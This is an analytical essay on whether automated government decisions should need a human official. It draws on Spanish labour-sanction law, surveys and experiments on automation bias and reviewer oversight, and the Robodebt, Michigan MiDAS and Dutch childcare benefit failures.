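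The Italian teachers were in this position, since they could not have a desirable post that went to a colleague. In such procedures, an authority would have to treat the whole ranking as unfavourable to someone and check the winners too. It would also have to delay the grants or keep some money back. Otherwise, an official who upholds a losing firm's complaint may find the fund empty and have to take back a grant from a firm that has already hired staff.

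Some decisions affect third parties even without a competition, as when a building permit benefits the owner but reduces a neighbour's light. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, German scholars rule out full automation where third parties must take part in the procedure. A rule based on adverse outcomes needs a similar exception, or it will classify the permit only by its effect on the applicant.

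### A human when someone objects

Spain automates some labour sanctions and brings in an inspector only if the accused employer objects. Royal Decree-law 2/2021 recognised infringement records that the labour inspectorate's software produces without an official's direct involvement. In such a record, the inspectorate alleges that an employer broke labour or social security law, for example by not paying contributions. The record starts a procedure that can end in a fine. Goerlich Peset (2021), in *Decisiones administrativas automatizadas en materia social*, considers the reform pioneering. Spain already processed camera-based traffic offences automatically, but he knew of no similar law for records built from an authority's own databases.

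The government adopted the detailed regulation in August 2021. Under the January draft that Goerlich Peset analysed, the procedure depends on the employer's answer. If she does not respond, software also generates the proposed sanction. If she reports different facts, says the record describes the facts inadequately, or claims she could not defend herself properly, the file goes to an official with inspection powers, who must write a report on her objections. The case then continues under the ordinary rules.

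Suppose the software accuses an employer of not paying contributions for a worker who had left the firm. If the employer objects that the worker had left, an inspector has to look into it. An employer who admits the facts but thinks the fine is too high has a weaker claim to an inspector's review, because her objection does not clearly fit any of the three grounds. The amount of the fine does not affect either employer's claim. An employer who overlooks the notice may receive a large fine without any inspector considering her case.

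Objecting may also carry a risk. Spanish law presumes that facts directly verified by a labour inspector are true unless the employer disproves them. Goerlich Peset thinks automated records probably lack this status, since no official has verified anything, but he considers the question open. Courts justify the presumption by the inspector's impartiality and expertise, and someone could argue that an algorithm has both. Even if the automated record lacks the presumption, the inspector's report on the objection might have it. If the inspector only repeated the software's findings, objecting would then have made the accusation harder to rebut. The regulation should therefore give weight only to facts the inspector has checked herself.

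The same decree gave the inspectorate direct access to social security data and raised the number of exceptions that allow the social security administration to share data from eight to fourteen. This lets the software find more violations, but also exposes more employers to automated records based on old or mistaken entries. The decree does not limit automated records to unpaid contributions, although the government's explanations of the draft focus on them. A union of labour inspectors publicly opposed the reform.

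Spain has allowed automated decisions on unemployment benefits since a 2009 decree, and a 2014 law extended them to other benefits. The 2021 decree added the registration of workers and the assessment and collection of contributions. Agency heads choose which procedures to automate. The provision does not require an official to step in before a decision takes effect, even one that ends a benefit. A recipient who disagrees normally has to complain to the agency before going to court. Under the *SCHUFA* judgment, the law that authorises the decision must also provide for human intervention.

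The provision has one exception, for non-contributory pensions, which go to older and disabled people who have little income and have not paid enough contributions for an ordinary pension. Goerlich Peset thinks this exception is the provision's only real effect, because Spain's general law would allow the other automated decisions anyway. The exception roughly tracks what is at stake, since the people it protects have few other means. But it does not cover contributory pensions, which can also be all that someone has to live on.

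## Experiments with affected people and with human reviewers

Laws that require human involvement rest on the assumptions that people accept a decision more readily when a person takes part in it, and that this person notices when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested both assumptions. If people want an official as much for a parking fine as for a disability benefit, the case for a uniform rule is stronger. If officials catch almost no mistakes, requiring their involvement achieves little, whether or not the rule depends on the stakes.

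### Do people want a human more when more is at stake?

Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, surveyed about 600 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant read thirty short descriptions of public decisions and used a slider from −100 to +100 to rate how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate. Of the participants, 294 read about decisions by a computer program and 305 read about decisions by people. The descriptions randomly varied the subject, the data used and the error rate (10 to 50 per cent). For the program, they also varied whether the organisation hired a professional to oversee it, only told citizens about it, or did neither. Another 400 people had rated how critical each type of decision was to someone's life.

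| Decision | How critical | Legitimacy when a program decides | Legitimacy when people decide | Gain from a human overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which potholes to fix | −8 | Baseline | Baseline | 2.3 (not significant) |
| School funding | 42 | −9.6 | −7.3 | 8.7 |
| Police patrols | 42 | −7.5 | −2.5 (not significant) | 16.8 |
| Public health services | 67 | −13.3 | −12.0 | 12.7 |
| Parole | 66 | −13.6 | −9.8 | 19.0 |

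The two legitimacy columns show the change in points compared with decisions about potholes. The last column shows how much an overseer added compared with only telling citizens that a program decides.

Participants found more important decisions less legitimate, whether a program or a person made them. On a 200-point scale, a program's parole decisions scored 13.6 points below its pothole decisions, and the gap for human decision-makers was 9.8 points. Less than four points of the drop are therefore specific to the program, and for health services the figure is little more than one point. Most of the effect seems to be unease about any fallible authority making important decisions, and having an official decide would not remove that.

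The gain from adding an overseer is better evidence for a proportional rule. An overseer raised scores by 19 points for parole decisions and by almost nothing for pothole decisions, although Waldman and Martin had predicted that the gain would shrink as decisions became more important. But the gain did not rise steadily with importance, since an overseer helped more with police patrols than with health services, which people had rated as more critical.

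But the overseer may not have made human decisions in the sense used here. The description said only that the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the decision, so participants could have imagined someone who tests the program and never opens an individual file. The result supports more human involvement as the stakes rise, but that involvement could be oversight of the system. Programs with an overseer averaged 8.9 points, compared with −8.7 for people deciding alone. This comparison may favour the programs, because the descriptions of human decisions did not mention supervision.

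### Importance, complexity and outcome

Parole decisions are more important than decisions about potholes, but they are also harder to make well, and each concerns one person instead of a whole street. People who prefer human involvement in parole decisions could therefore be favouring human judgement in difficult cases, whatever is at stake.

Nagtegaal (2021), in *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions*, ran two survey experiments in which 109 Dutch and 126 British public employees rated the fairness of procedures for simple and complex decisions that managers make about staff. For simple decisions, employees considered the procedure fairer when an algorithm decided. For complex ones, they preferred a manager, alone or with an algorithm's help, to an algorithm alone. Université Laval's summary of the research, *La perception des agents publics au sujet de la justice procédurale*,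 gives a daily expense allowance as an example of a simple decision and a performance appraisal as a complex one. Employees thought managers were biased and subjective about the simple decisions, while algorithms were objective.

These results support the discretion rule more than a proportional one, since they link the wish for a human to complexity and not to the size of the loss. But the more complex decisions were probably also more important, since an appraisal can affect someone's career and an expense allowance usually can't. According to Université Laval, the research also did not separate technical difficulty from moral judgement, and all the participants did office or customer-service work.

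Employees also liked having a manager confirm an algorithm's simple decisions. This supports a uniform rule, but the check caused no delay in the survey, and an applicant who had to wait six weeks for it might answer differently.

Whether people got the outcome they wanted could matter more than the decision's importance or complexity, but Waldman and Martin did not vary this. Their participants rated decisions about other people, and every description mentioned mistakes. The earlier research they cite is mixed on the effect of outcomes. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people will accept a decision that goes against them if the procedure was fair, but later studies of American courts found that people consider a court less legitimate when they disagree with its rulings.

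The disability withdrawal is important, often complex and unfavourable, so a preference for an official there would not show which of the three features people care about. It would be more informative to compare a 9,000-euro pension that software grants based on age with an 80-euro fine for a driver who says she stopped to help a pedestrian. The pension is important, simple and favourable, while the fine is minor, complex and unfavourable. If people wanted a human only for the fine, a rule based on the stakes would require one for the pension instead.

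The slider may also be a crude measure of how much people care about harm. Each additional ten percentage points of mistakes by the program lowered its legitimacy by about 12 points for potholes and 11 for parole, not a significant difference. Participants probably reacted to the percentage without thinking much about what each mistake would do to someone. Otherwise, the result would mean that they considered it no worse to keep the wrong person in prison than to fix the wrong pothole.

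### What preferences can show about dignity

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, found that people considered personnel decisions less fair when an algorithm made them, even when the decisions were identical. People thought that the algorithm reduced them to numbers and ignored their circumstances. This resembles the complaint that machine judgment treats a person as an object, and it suggests that the feeling is not limited to philosophers and constitutional lawyers.

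But a procedure can feel disrespectful without violating anyone's dignity. An official who adds up points on a form also reduces the applicant to a number, and people may object to algorithms because they expect them to make more mistakes. The preference could also change with experience, as Huq suggested. The studies by Nagtegaal and by Waldman and Martin were published before chatbots became everyday tools, so their participants may have pictured algorithms very differently from the way people do now.

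Araujo, Brosius and colleagues (2023) surveyed 6,643 people in ten European countries for *Humans vs. AI* and found that trust and political attitudes generally influence how people see automated decisions. If dignity depended on such attitudes, the same parking software could be compatible with drivers' dignity in one country and violate it in another. Legislators can use surveys to learn what people find demeaning and which procedures they are likely to accept. But surveys can't settle whether the state owes a driver an official's attention, because it could owe this even if most people were indifferent.

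None of these experiments asked welfare claimants about their own cases, so they do not test Huq's suggestion that claimants might prefer a machine to a judgemental official. People who have lost a benefit would give more relevant answers than onlookers, because they know what it is like to explain a missed appointment to a website, or to an official who does not believe them.

In Waldman and Martin's study, the overseer made programs seem more legitimate even though participants were told that 10 to 50 per cent of the decisions were wrong. The overseer had apparently left many mistakes in place. An agency could therefore gain public acceptance by hiring someone who corrects very little.

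### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

In 2022 Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, published a critique of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies therefore do harm, by making flawed software look legitimate and letting those who bought it shift the blame to the staff who use it. The reaction to Waldman and Martin's overseer fits this second objection. Whether the first is right depends on how reviewers behave.

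A common explanation for poor review is automation bias, which psychologists first studied in fields such as aviation and health care. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) tested for it in a public-sector task. Participants in the Netherlands played members of a school board who had to choose which of three teachers would lose her job. They saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a score predicting her future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. The researchers told half of them that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that consultants had.

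In two experiments with 1,509 members of the public, participants were about as likely to choose the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm (11.1 per cent) as when it came from consultants (10.5 per cent). Around four in five chose the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead. In a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, the odds of following the score were 46 per cent lower when it came from an algorithm.

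This is good evidence that people do not automatically obey a computer, but weaker evidence that they catch its errors. Participants had learned that the scores were 95 per cent accurate, so some of those who ignored them may have been wrong to do so. Participants also had the contrary evidence right beside the score and only one decision to make, whereas an official who reviews hundreds of files a day may see nothing on the screen that contradicts the software.

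Human review on request is closer to the conditions of the experiment than mandatory review of every case. When a benefit recipient writes that she was in hospital on the day of her assessment, the official can compare her account with the software's result. Officials who must review every case often have to find the contrary evidence themselves. The experiment therefore supports a uniform right to object more strongly than a uniform duty to check.

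### Accepting the advice that fits a prejudice

Reviewers can also accept advice selectively, following it when it matches what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in their second experiment by varying the name of the teacher with the lowest score. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent chose to dismiss her when she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one. Whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants made no significant difference. The evidence is fairly weak, since the surname effect was significant only in a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction.

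By contrast, the civil servants in the third experiment were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. They took part in February 2021, just after a scandal over childcare benefits had brought down the Dutch government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, awareness can change how officials treat advice, but the experiment does not show how long the change lasts or whether it extends to decisions that nobody is monitoring.

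Studies of American criminal justice found results similar to those of the second experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe research by Stevenson (2018) on Kentucky's requirement that judges consider a risk score before deciding whether to detain defendants until trial. Judges released more defendants at first, but the effect almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to override a low score when the defendant was black. In experiments by Green and Chen in 2019, members of the public likewise followed a score more readily when it rated a black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk.

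The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on discrimination, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had done timed arithmetic or played a game that tested whether they repaid money, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

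Some professionals decided alone, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Although the researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, participants followed it as readily as the fair one. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no gender preference, while those who used the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians.

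Yet the participants often departed from the AI's advice to suit their own preferences. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They earned no more with the AI than without it, although most would have earned significantly more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this behaviour as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The participants still followed the AI often enough to adopt some of its discrimination.

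The earnings comparison may exaggerate how good the AI was, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same group of applicants. Still, the experiment is a problem for any rule that treats a human decision as a safeguard, especially in serious cases, where wrong reversals do the most harm.

In the experiment, removing gender from the model was also more effective against gender discrimination than asking professionals to oversee a model that used it. This protection takes less work, since an agency can apply it through system oversight before any cases arrive, whether the software issues fines or withdraws benefits. But the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias, so correcting the software did not correct all the prejudices of the people using it.

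### Do reviewers do better when more is at stake?

A proportional rule would be more attractive if officials naturally took more care over serious cases. Two recent sets of experiments gave conflicting results on whether they do.

In Johnson's *Raising the Stakes* (2025), 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in images of creatures built from blocks. They first judged 40 images alone and later judged them again with advice from an AI, apparently without noticing the repetition. The AI was wrong about 12 of the 40. One group, told that the disease was mild, could earn a bonus of £1.50. The other, told that it was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, could earn £4.50.

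The high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis with AI advice but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the AI's mistakes. When participants had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, those in the low-stakes group typically kept their own answer in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent in the high-stakes group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer, but this link was mostly absent in the high-stakes group.

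Johnson suggests that people under pressure may hand over responsibility when they can't verify their own judgement, but an experiment with 52 participants can't establish that. Both groups also gave the task the highest importance rating on average, so the stakes may not have felt different to them.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports a modest benefit from higher stakes in experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately used an AI that was wrong almost every time, though more capable models often answered most of these questions correctly. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for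 each wrong one.

In the third study, which reminded participants of the payments before every question, they asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.3 when it was not. Payments raised their share of correct answers from 11 to 16 per cent. People without AI got about 27 or 28 per cent right with or without payments, so the payments closed only about a third of the gap. In the second study, payments hardly narrowed the gap because people without AI improved as well.

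AI advice also made people much less willing to admit that they did not know. Without payments, participants in the third study declined to answer 32 per cent of the questions when they had no AI and 2 per cent when they had it. Payments raised these figures to 41 and 8 per cent. The fourth study displayed the advice automatically, as an official's screen might, and found about the same effect. An official reviewing the disability benefit needs to be able to conclude that the file lacks enough information and phone the recipient. If a recommendation on the screen makes that less likely, she may approve the withdrawal of a benefit from someone who was in hospital.

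Marcoccia and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because their samples were much larger and they found three times that accuracy improved. But ten cents and a film question are very different from a disability file. Participants also bore the consequences of their own errors, which officials usually don't. If an official is wrong, the recipient loses 9,000 euros a year and the official's salary stays the same. Officials may still care a great deal about the person in the file, but these experiments don't measure how much that improves their checking.

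The case for a proportional rule does not depend on reviewers improving as the stakes rise. A wrong disability withdrawal costs about 112 times as much as a wrong 80-euro fine. Suppose errors were equally common in both kinds of case, but officials corrected a fifth fewer of them in disability cases, roughly the drop in Johnson's experiment. Reviewing a disability case would still prevent about 90 times as much harm, on average, as reviewing a fine. Reviewers would have to be far worse at serious cases to cancel that advantage, unless they also reversed many correct decisions.

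### Rare errors, time and blame

Errors were probably easier to notice in the experiments than they would be in an agency. Johnson's AI was wrong in 30 per cent of cases, and the AI used by Marcoccia and colleagues was almost always wrong. If software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, an official who reviews 20 files a day sees a mistake every two and a half days on average. She gets used to agreeing with the software because it is right about every file in between.

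Psychologists have found that people overlook things they seldom encounter. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a benefit file is a different task, but a similar effect would make officials worse at finding the software's errors as the software improved and errors became rarer.

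A proportional rule does not avoid this problem, because withdrawals of disability benefits may be wrong as rarely as parking fines. It does limit the number of files, so officials can spend longer on each. A larger share of the files that officials see will contain mistakes if people have to request a review, or if a filter selects doubtful cases.

Giving reviewers more time may help less than one would hope. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied whether an AI gave correct answers. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. Neither time pressure nor payment for accuracy eliminated this pattern. Johnson's high-stakes group took more time without becoming more accurate. Reviewers still need enough time, since nobody can check a medical file in half a minute. But an official can spend a quarter of an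 hour on a file and use it to find reasons to agree with the software.

Fear of blame gives her another reason to agree. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the software is wrong to withdraw a benefit. If she cared only about getting the case right, she would stop the withdrawal. But if her manager investigates mistaken reversals and not mistaken approvals, she faces a 40 per cent risk of investigation if she stops the withdrawal and none if she approves it. That risk may influence her more in serious cases, because managers pay more attention to them.

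The experiments offer only indirect evidence about blame. In interviews after their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. The professionals were 13 volunteers from private business, so officials may behave differently. But a rule that lets officials override software has little effect if their employer makes them afraid to do so.

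### Which remedies have worked?

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes overreliance on AI to incentives rather than personal failings. If an official is paid the same for agreeing with the software as for checking it, agreeing is easier. In an experiment with 180 participants, dynamic incentives reduced overreliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI. Static incentives encouraged participants to pursue the reward at the expense of good decisions. A benefits agency that paid officials for each reversal would invite the same behaviour, because officials could earn more by reversing correct decisions.

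Explanations and warnings have a mixed record. Gaudeul and colleagues showed professionals how much each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade, but the professionals still followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Johnson cites research in which explanations made some people trust AI too much and others too little. He also cites promising results from techniques that force people to think before accepting advice. In one such technique, the official records her own judgement before she sees the recommendation. This would take longer, so it suits small numbers of serious cases better than large numbers of minor ones, such as parking fines.

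Better guidance might help, but these experiments did not test that. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted to know when they should override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear guidelines, as well as feedback on each decision-maker's performance and possible biases. It also recommends moving from relying on individual overseers to a system that addresses the biases of both people and AI.

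Johnson also cites a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others, which suggests that people working with AI often do worse than people or AI working alone. An authority therefore can't assume that an official and software together will decide better than either would alone. It has to compare the error rates of the software alone, the official alone and the two together on the same cases.

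*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can tell whether automation bias has distorted a decision without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. Working that out is manageable when the question is whether a recipient earned more than a fixed limit, but much harder when the reviewer has to protect fundamental rights. In hiring, for example, a statistical measure of fairness chosen by the software's supplier may not match what anti-discrimination law requires.

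Planted errors, such as the deliberately wrong withdrawals suggested earlier, avoid part of this difficulty because the agency already knows the answers. Airports use a similar method when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage. Planting errors also makes them more common, so it might keep officials alert as well as measure their performance. It can't show whether officials would notice a kind of mistake that nobody at the agency has thought of.

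Under Green's alternative, before an agency could use an algorithm, it would have to justify doing so and give evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval. Green would apply this to government algorithms generally, but legislators could require more evidence when the stakes are higher. For example, a city might have to publish the results of monthly samples of its parking fines. Before counting its officials' involvement as a safeguard, a benefits agency might have to show that they correct a substantial share of planted errors and reverse few correct decisions.

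## What happened in deployed benefit and sanction systems

Agencies seldom plant deliberate errors in cases to measure how many their officials catch. But when a benefit system fails badly enough, an inquiry or a court forces a review of the case files. Reviewers can then ask who looked at each case and what that person could have changed.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services began the programme popularly known as Robodebt in 2015. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), it was meant to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The department took each person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with those reports. If the figures differed, the system automatically raised a debt, according to Information Age.

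Suppose a woman earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. The software averages her income over the whole year, which comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, the software calculates that the department overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight. It issues a demand for A$5,850, although she owes nothing. To disprove the debt, she may have to find payslips from six years ago.

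Averaging is reliable only for people with a steady income, and many people claim benefits because their income is unsteady. The method also breached the Social Security Act. University of Sydney (2023) counts 794,000 false debts against about 526,000 people, worth A$1.751 billion in total, or about A$2,200 per debt on average. *Accountability and justice* gives an earlier estimate of about 433,000 people and nearly the same sum. Some people borrowed or used up their pension savings to pay. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reports that the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that finished in 2023, identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices.

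Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Robodebt raised roughly eight times as many debts a year. The case for bringing back manual review seems simple. If each review had cost A$100, reviewing every debt would have cost A$79 million. The scheme was supposed to raise A$1.7 billion but instead cost the Commonwealth A$565 million, according to Eureka Street.

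But officers who accepted averaging would have prevented very little. In the first version of the programme listed by Services Australia, the "Manual Intervention Process", staff handled the cases and could still rely on averaged income. An official's review would have been worth the money only if she had to establish what the recipient earned in each fortnight. A rule that requires a person to decide does not by itself specify what evidence she needs.

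People could request human review of their debts, but Carney (2023), in *The Automated Welfare State*, reports that external review corrected only 0.05 per cent of them, about 400. Carney, who had ruled against averaging as a member of the tribunal that heard these appeals, thinks the government "gamed" the process. The department could accept a loss, cancel one person's debt and carry on averaging everyone else's income, because the tribunal did not publish its first-instance social security decisions. When all the cases share a fault, one person's right to a human reviewer does little for the others unless somebody has to act on what the reviewer finds.

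Frontline staff had also warned of the problem, and lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two public servants had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared four others. One of the two had intentionally misled officials preparing a submission to Cabinet, according to Information Age. An official checking individual debts could hardly have corrected that.

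The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, none of which requires a human decision in every case. The Commission called for a clear path to review, explanations in plain language, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. It also recommended a body to audit automated decisions and a system for bringing important tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials. New budget proposals would have to state whether they need a change in the law. These are mostly forms of system oversight, and they would apply regardless of the size of a debt.

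A rule requiring human involvement only in discretionary decisions would probably have allowed Robodebt to run without it, since dividing annual income by 26 involves no discretion. A rule covering all adverse outcomes would have required an official for every debt, while a threshold of A$1,000 would have left smaller debts to the software.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar mistake over shorter periods. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), looked for discrepancies between the wages employers reported and the benefits people claimed. From October 2013 to August 2015, it could also decide that a claimant had committed fraud and collect the money.

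The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how MiDAS penalized claimants. The system sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it treated her silence as proof that she had intentionally misled the agency. If she did reply, certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when she had indicated that the mistake was unintentional. The program had no means of determining intent. After the finding, it demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpaid amount. She had 30 days to appeal, after which the agency could take her tax refunds and part of her wages.

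Claimants therefore stood to lose much more than the disputed benefit. The agency charged one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, 34,475 dollars, of which 28,380 was a penalty. She had stopped claiming in 2013 and admitted that she no longer read all the agency's messages. In May 2014, an examiner reviewed her file and opened the fraud case, which caused the system to post a questionnaire to her online account. A year later, her failure to answer it led to a finding of fraud. A person had been involved in her case, but before she was asked to respond.

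The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). It reversed the findings in 85 per cent of the 40,195 cases that software alone had resolved, and in 44 per cent of the 22,589 cases that the software had referred to an investigator. The better-known error rate of 93 per cent, in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

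The gap between the 85 and 44 per cent error rates is about the closest thing to a field test of human involvement in a benefit system. However, the agency did not assign the cases at random, so the gap does not show that investigators halved the error rate. The software may have referred cases to them that differed from the rest, and that difference may explain some of the gap.

The comparison could also understate the investigators' contribution, because the review covered only cases that ended in a penalty. Suppose 850 of every 1,000 accusations in both groups were unfounded, and investigators upheld all 150 sound ones. They would have had to dismiss about 732 of the 850 unfounded accusations, or 86 per cent, for 44 per cent of the remaining penalties to be wrong. But the published figures also fit the possibility that investigators dismissed none, in which case the whole gap comes from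 the selection of cases.

The errors that the investigators left uncorrected are easier to explain. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases with staff involvement, lists reasons for 6,872 reversals. In 72 per cent, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, which made her appear to have worked in weeks when she was unemployed. The federal Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Another 15 per cent were reversed because the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information, so a phone call at the start would have helped those people.

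According to the court, staff who decided cases used the same logic trees as the software. An official who has to find fraud whenever a questionnaire goes unanswered is not making a human decision in any useful sense, because she has no authority to decide otherwise. A consulting firm, CSG, had recommended that examiners review the system's proposed decisions, but they would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered the penalty too harsh, though that reluctance might have been the agency's most useful safeguard.

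The files also show how hard it can be to prove afterwards that a person made a decision. One of the agency's witnesses believed that an examiner had made the findings against another claimant, but the court noted that the system had marked each status change as automatic and that the changes took place within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An authority that relies on human involvement needs to log what the official opened and changed, as well as the official's name.

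In most of the reversed cases, people had received money to which they were not entitled, but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency could properly ask for the overpayment back, but was wrong to accuse and penalize them. A threshold that counted only the disputed benefit would therefore have underrated the harm. A threshold that included the penalty, or an adverse-outcome rule, would have caught cases like Cahoo's, provided that the official could find that there was no intent. The German discretion rule might not have applied, because intent is a condition of the penalty and not a choice left to the agency.

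About 3,000 people will share a 20-million-dollar settlement, or roughly 6,700 dollars each before any lawyers' fees, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). A court gave final approval more than eight years after the agency had switched off the automatic fraud findings. A separate claim against the agency's supervisors failed because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of the appeal ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

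Michigan now forbids fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer, but the law does not prevent long waits for a decision. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a state audit found that the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022 and had made no payments in nearly 80 per cent of them. Some of those claims were no doubt fraudulent. But an honest claimant whose payments stop during an investigation loses that income just as she would if the agency had found her guilty, and the ban on automated findings does not help her. A duty to involve a human therefore needs to cover the suspension of payments too.

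### Officials throughout: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, people took part in nearly every stage of the decisions to stop and reclaim childcare allowances. The tax authority pays these allowances to parents in advance and settles the amount later. During the 2010s, officials who suspected fraud at certain childcare agencies stopped the allowances of whole groups of the agencies' customers. They asked parents for documents, judged the documents incomplete and demanded the money back. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and many owed tens of thousands of euros.

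The authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. Suppose childcare costs 12,000 euros a year, the allowance covers 10,000 and the parent must pay the other 2,000. If she could prove only 1,800 of her payments, officials would demand back the full 10,000 because of the missing 200. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019, so a parent could object, have an official reconsider her case, appeal to a judge and still lose.

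A self-learning program scored applications for risk, and one of its factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials began each examination knowing only that the program had flagged the applicant as suspicious, not why.

*The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State* (Ranchordás, 2024) describes the outcome as thousands of people being flagged, investigated and sanctioned as potential fraudsters, although they had never intended to commit fraud. Officials were already making the decisions, so neither the strict uniform rule nor a stakes threshold, however low, would have changed much. This is the clearest evidence against treating an official's presence as a sufficient safeguard, and it comes from decisions with very high stakes.

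One response is to give officials more room to make exceptions. Ranchordás doubts that this can work as a general solution, because broad exceptions conflict with consistency and efficiency, and she thinks individual treatment should remain exceptional. In the Dutch case, her caution is a reason to change the rule itself. If the law had limited repayment to what the parent could not account for, an official or a program could have applied it and demanded 200 euros. Parents would still have needed someone to help them find a missing receipt, but a mistake would have cost them far less.

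A Dutch court took a similarly broad view of safeguards in its 2020 judgment on SyRI, a system that linked government databases to flag possible fraud. Officials screened the flags and investigated before anyone faced a sanction, but the court still considered the safeguards inadequate. The government had not disclosed the risk model, people were not automatically told that they had been flagged, and the law did not require a thorough independent review before each project. The court also recognised that a flag could significantly affect someone's private life even before any sanction.

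### Risk scores in Sweden and Denmark

Swedish and Danish authorities also use software to choose whom to investigate. In *The Right to Social Security* (2025), edited by Jongste, Klosse and colleagues, Spijkstra describes how Sweden's Social Insurance Agency quietly ran large experiments with algorithms that scored recipients on their supposed likelihood of fraud. Denmark's benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark, also uses fraud-detection algorithms. The software flags a recipient, officials investigate her, and she may then lose some or all of her benefit. People often call these systems automated sanctioning, although the software does not usually impose the sanction itself.

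Spijkstra reports that the algorithms in both countries labelled some people high-risk because of their ethnicity. In Sweden, gender, income and education also affected the score. Both authorities kept their models secret, arguing that fraudsters might otherwise learn to avoid detection. The Dutch city of Rotterdam, which scored welfare recipients similarly, disclosed its code. Outsiders could study the program, but recipients still could not work out how it had used their data.

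An honest official at the end of the process may never notice the bias. In a hypothetical case, two groups each contain 10,000 recipients, 500 of whom have made a small reporting mistake. The software sends 1,000 people from the first group and 100 from the second for investigation, but within each group its selections are no better than chance. If officials find every mistake among the people they investigate, they will penalise about 50 people in the first group and five in the second. Each sanction is correct when judged on its own file, but members of the first group are ten times as likely to be penalised, and about 945 people who made the same mistake are not penalised at all.

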